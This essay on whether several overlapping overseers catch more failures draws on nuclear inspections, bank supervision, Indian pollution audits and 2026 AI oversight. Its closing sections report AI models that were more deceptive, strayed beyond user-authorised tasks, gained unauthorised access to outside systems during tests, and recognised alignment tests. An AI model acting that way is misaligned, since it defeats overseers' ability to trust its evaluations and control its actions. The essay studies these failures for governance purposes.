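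Wasil recounts that Iranian whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. IAEA inspections then confirmed violations, and the Security Council's sanctions led to a deal in which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018. In January of that year, before the withdrawal, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from Iran's nuclear archive, according to FDD (2019), a think tank that campaigns against the Iranian government. Israel passed material to the IAEA, whose inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared.

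In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors back into them by 19 November 2026. Its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, is unaccounted for. In the previous quarter the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that an interim deal between the United States and Iran was supposed to bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites. But in September, four Western powers said that Iran had not even told the agency exactly where its fourth declared enrichment plant was (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

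The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. Observers saw the move as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran, China and Russia argue that the attacks have made normal inspections unworkable, and they want guarantees against further attacks before inspections resume, according to *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. The agency says no technical obstacle prevents its return.

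Whoever is to blame, inspectors could no longer track Iran's uranium after two of the states that had been monitoring the country attacked it. Simple calculations of how much redundancy helps assume that one overseer's actions don't disable another. An AI agency could face a similar problem if a government used the agency's findings to choose sabotage targets, because other governments would then have a reason to keep inspectors out.

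This record probably makes the IAEA look worse than it is. Secret programmes that come to light are easy to list, but nobody can count the governments that decided against one because they expected inspectors to catch them.

### What an AI inspectorate could learn

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The agency compares three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors measure, and what other sources show, including news, databases and tips from other states. Krawec credits this redundancy with making the agency work. But the first two streams depend on the inspected state's cooperation, and Iran cut off most of both at once. In Iraq, inspectors had measured only what the state had reported. Only the third stream can continue when a state refuses to cooperate.

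The same is true of the three AI tools that Krawec discusses in detail. A public database of news, leaks, patents and chip shipments is the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports from developers, for example on misuse or the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards, are moderately feasible. Compulsory inventories of the hardware in data centres are the least feasible for now, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. The database would be the hardest for a developer to shut off, but it would probably reveal less about what an unreleased model can do than an inspection would.

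Meeting a target can also give false reassurance. The IAEA has formal goals for how quickly it should be able to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency appeared to meet those goals in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, while the violations continued. An AI agency could likewise test every declared model on time and still miss undeclared ones.

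In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks computing power may be easier to track than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC, dominates advanced chipmaking and another, ASML, supplies its key machines. An agency could probably watch the ten largest data centres, but watching the top thousand would be much harder. It might be harder still to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated AI research. Inspectors could also have less time. The Iran deal was meant to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, whereas some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds. Quarterly inspections would be useless against such changes, and even a brief loss of access could be serious.

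Even good inspections would not settle how to respond to a violation. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, observed that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. Wasil draws a similar lesson from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can order an inspection at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but tougher measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia itself had used such weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil still considers inspectorates valuable for establishing facts, but expects compliance to vary with politics. An AI agreement might therefore be most useful for giving safety research more time.

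### Police departments and bank examiners

Elinor Ostrom's case for many centres rests partly on studies of American policing. In *Does Local Community Control of Police Make a Difference?* (1973), Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared three small communities near Indianapolis that had their own police with three similar neighbourhoods patrolled by the city's much larger force. Residents with small departments generally reported better service, including faster responses. A related study found that policing in two poor, mostly Black villages outside Chicago was about as good as in similar Chicago neighbourhoods, although the city spent more than ten times as much.

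These were matched comparisons, so the communities may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. They also compared small departments with large ones, not two departments with one. Ostrom reported in her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that departments in 80 metropolitan areas rarely provided the same service to the same people. The police studies therefore support having many centres, but provide little evidence about redundancy.

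Ostrom also found that metropolitan areas were more efficient when they had many patrol forces but few providers of specialised services such as forensic work. AI oversight might divide in the same way, with many regulators watching how hospitals, banks and schools use AI and a few centres testing the most advanced models. But the regulators would then depend on the centres' tests, and most of them could not tell if a test had missed something. Nor could residents, although they can tell whether a patrol car arrives.

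American bank supervision comes closer to redundancy, because two overseers examine the same firm. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied banks that federal and state examiners take turns visiting. Because the law sets the schedule, the study could compare how federal and state examiners treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset these downgrades by raising ratings more often.

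Where state examiners were more lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid. This part of the evidence is weaker because states differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. The examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and sometimes had fewer resources. An honest overseer with different priorities can therefore undermine a stricter one.

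This is an argument against letting the latest verdict on an AI company replace the previous one. If two safety institutes took turns assessing a company, a warning from one could stand until both agreed to lift it. The bank study also shows a benefit of overlap, since the state examiners' leniency would have been much harder to detect if nobody else had examined the same banks.

The alternating schedule kept banks from choosing their next examiner, but they could still change regulators by changing their type of licence. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress voted to abolish that office in 2010, after several large institutions it supervised had collapsed. AI companies would have similar opportunities if they could choose which country's approval to seek.

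### Auditors whom the company does not choose

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the strongest evidence, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. In independent measurements, 59% exceeded it.

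The two-year experiment covered 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians re-measured a sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

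Plants were chosen at random to change systems, so the new rules almost certainly caused the improvement. The experiment introduced several rules together, which makes it harder to tell which mattered most. Each plant still had only one main auditor, so much of the gain probably came from giving that auditor better incentives. The re-measurements added a second overseer, but only for a sample of readings.

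Sampling works less well when there are few audits. Suppose technicians re-measure one reading in five. The chance that they re-measure at least one falsified reading is 89% if an auditor falsifies ten, but only 36% if the auditor falsifies two. An AI company may release only a few major models a year, so someone would need to re-check every important audit with a different test.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a similar separation between AI companies and their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would help pay for the system. By contrast, leading AI companies have agreed to hire their own external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs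 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The clearinghouse would remove the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, who needed to please the firms that hired them. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and the state's pollution regulator could close a plant. If AI companies could opt out, those with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. The memo's four main recommendations don't include re-checking either, although the clearinghouse's oversight of auditors could include it.

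The clearinghouse would also be a single hub, so one bad standard could give every auditor it accredited the same blind spot. If captured, it could send the most lenient auditor to a favoured company. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to the same political pressure. A public lottery would make rigged assignments easier to spot. To catch bad standards, a second body would have to repeat some audits with its own tests and funding the clearinghouse did not control.

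## Evidence from AI oversight itself: safety institutes, regulators and company checks

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI oversight. The evidence consists of a few individual cases, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, with no comparison group. These cases can show how an overseer failed or helped, but not how often that happens or whether another arrangement would have done better.

### The American safety institute in 2026

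The Biden administration created the US institute within the Commerce Department to test models that companies shared voluntarily, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct it, then dropped him within days. The department said it had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* blames the White House for dropping Burns and links the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.

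Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the institute still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent agency was filling in.

The institute also published less. In May, according to Transformer, the department removed details of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website. In June, officials told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the Republican senator asked the White House to let the institute publish its research where possible. Despite the pause, the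 institute and its UK counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited that assessment in August when he demanded to know why other findings had stopped appearing.

In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

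Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the institute's findings to please the industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since the institute might gain money and influence while the public hears nothing from it. If overseers are to correct each other, publication probably matters more than prestige, because a second tester can't challenge findings it never sees. A published report that embarrassed a leading American company would be a good sign.

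The June order told the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers that take part give the government the most capable models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. The paper suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on developers' money. But these centres depend on the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of, so pressure from the top of the department could reach both. The tests also wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological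 weapon, because they only measure hacking skill.

### What other overseers could take over

If CAISSI closed tomorrow, others could replace some of its work fairly easily. Anyone can download and test a Chinese model with public weights, and the UK institute has already helped test one, Kimi K3. The UK institute also tests unreleased American models, and has a much larger budget than CAISSI. But it depends on American companies for access to those models, and they might withdraw it if Washington asked. One decision by the US government could then stop both institutes from testing unreleased American models.

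Private evaluators can also test models and publish what their agreements allow. Neither they nor the British can readily do work that depends on being inside the US government, such as using American secrets about weapons and hostile states, or warning other federal agencies with official authority. The NSA can do some of this, but it works in secret.

State laws can legally bind AI companies, which CAISI never could. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow safety plans, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to CIO Dive. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, while California's similar law has been in force since January 2026. However, state officials who receive a safety plan learn mostly what the company chose to include.

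New York is also building a centre to test frontier systems independently and train safety experts, the governor's office said in November 2026 (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Donors gave $30 million and the state added $25 million (SUNY, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026). The total equals five and a half years of CAISI's budget. The centre could survive a hostile administration in Washington, which makes it a useful backup. But the RAISE Act requires developers only to describe their own tests, not to hand over unreleased models, so the centre would need their cooperation to test anything before release.

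### Evidence of capture

CAISI's troubles seem to come more from political control than from industry capture. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, although a company might well prefer a friendly federal tester to state laws with fines.

The early evidence on industry capture comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy how companies influence it. Fifteen described agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control over the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned the media. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that overemphasize some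 goals at the expense of others.

The interviews record the opinions of a small group about one country. They show which channels informed people had noticed, but not how much any channel changed a law. They also can't easily separate capture from useful advice, since companies know more about their models than anyone else does. As the Burns affair illustrates, an institute that hires from AI companies may bring in their outlook, but it would lose much of the available expertise if it refused to hire from them.

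Changes to a particular bill are somewhat better evidence. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. After the industry lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back, and in December she signed the original on the understanding that lawmakers would make her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Industry influence could explain this sequence, but so could a sincere wish by Hochul to match California's rules, a change that the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed because it made companies' obligations clearer.

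Companies have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI regulation. The spending shows that companies expect influence to be worth paying for and that they want different policies, but it doesn't show that any regulator has changed a decision as a result.

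A company can also write the first draft of a law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Even a company that wants regulation may therefore propose a law that leaves fewer overseers.

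The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Trump administration's cuts to agencies and its susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. If the administration is susceptible in this way, a company that won over the White House could influence CAISSI and perhaps the NSA at the same time, but it would still have to deal with California and New York.

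### One regulator or fifty-one

The main American dispute about having one AI overseer or many is whether those states keep their powers. Fifty states and the federal government could each regulate AI developers, but New York and California have set the rules for the most advanced models while Congress has struggled to agree, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Some other laws in the dispute address different harms. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's, which bans algorithmic discrimination, according to CIO Dive. For the most dangerous models, the realistic choice at present is therefore closer to having one regulator or three (the federal government, New York and California).

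The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. Congress can override them but has hesitated to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

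The case for a single national rulebook is stronger for AI development than for most uses of AI. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislature. Most states also have nobody who could judge a frontier developer's safety case. OpenAI's complaint that a patchwork of state laws diverts effort from safety also has some merit, though the overlap between New York and California is a mild example. California generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but a company that meets the shorter deadline can use much the same report for both.

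The objection is that suspending state laws removes working overseers before anyone knows whether their replacement works, and three years is a long time in AI. In late 2026, CAISSI had no permanent director, no power to compel developers and a budget smaller than the gift New York received from its donors. A federal law with binding duties, a well-staffed enforcer and protection from political interference might justify the suspension.

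Plans in the House in November 2026 would instead keep stricter state laws. Federal rules would be a floor that states could exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A floor keeps the states as a backup if the federal regulator weakens, and removes any benefit from moving to a lenient state, but it does not give companies the single rulebook they want. It also protects the public only as far as state rules differ in substance. If New York closely copies California's law, both laws will probably omit any danger that California's drafters overlooked.

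### Company checks and a second reader

Companies can stop a model faster than any regulator, and sometimes do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

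This is good evidence that an internal check can override a commercial deadline. OpenAI's testers had the model before the public did, understood how the company had built it, and worked for people who could cancel the launch. An outside body would have struggled to match that. But a wrongly approved release gets no such attention, so we can infer little from one cancelled launch about how many dangerous models the check would miss.

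The outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a second reader can agree with a company's conclusion and still find weaknesses in its argument. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

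The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement. If good training made the models safe, their successors might be safe too, but safety that came from a lack of ability becomes less reassuring with each more capable release.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Ten more reviewers who saw only the public version would have missed this. The review was limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's report and the company could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

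METR had more access when it later reviewed a different risk, that AI would speed up its own development. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff the inside access Amodei had promised the month before. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

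Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that a company's own search missed, even before the review begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

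Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The criticism is fair about METR's power, since METR could not have stopped a release. It is less persuasive about the information METR provides, because METR's reviews publicly contradicted parts of Anthropic's case. A reviewer without authority can still alert a regulator that has some, if one exists.

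### Weaknesses that AI overseers share

Most of these overseers need the company's consent. CAISI, the UK institute and METR all depend largely on companies to let them examine unreleased models, so a company that stopped cooperating could shut out all three at once. It could also weaken their checks less visibly, by giving each of them an older version of the model or too little time. Their reports might then agree because they all lacked the same evidence.

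Companies also usually choose their outside evaluators. The Gujarat auditors showed the risk when companies pay the evaluators they choose, but an unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back. If several evaluators soften their conclusions for that reason, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Companies may also keep choosing the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one team makes the companies easier to compare, but a mistake in its method could affect all four assessments.

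Different evaluators may make the same mistake because they have few methods to choose from. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on that kind of test. If it only taught the model to do well on the test, every institute that used similar benchmarks would see good results. Shared suppliers create the same problem. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Any other developer using the same setup would have been exposed to the same error.

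Models that suspect they are being tested could mislead even overseers who are independent and use different benchmarks. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limit of its assessment that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of an Anthropic model very often considered that it might be in an alignment test. This suspicion doesn't prove that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. But if a model does, each new tester will see the same good behaviour, and adding testers will help much less than finding a different kind of evidence.

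An overseer who studied records of a model's ordinary work might notice behaviour that every formal evaluation had missed, because the model has less reason then to think it is being tested. But most of those records are on the company's servers, so unless a law required access, this overseer, like others, would need the company's permission.
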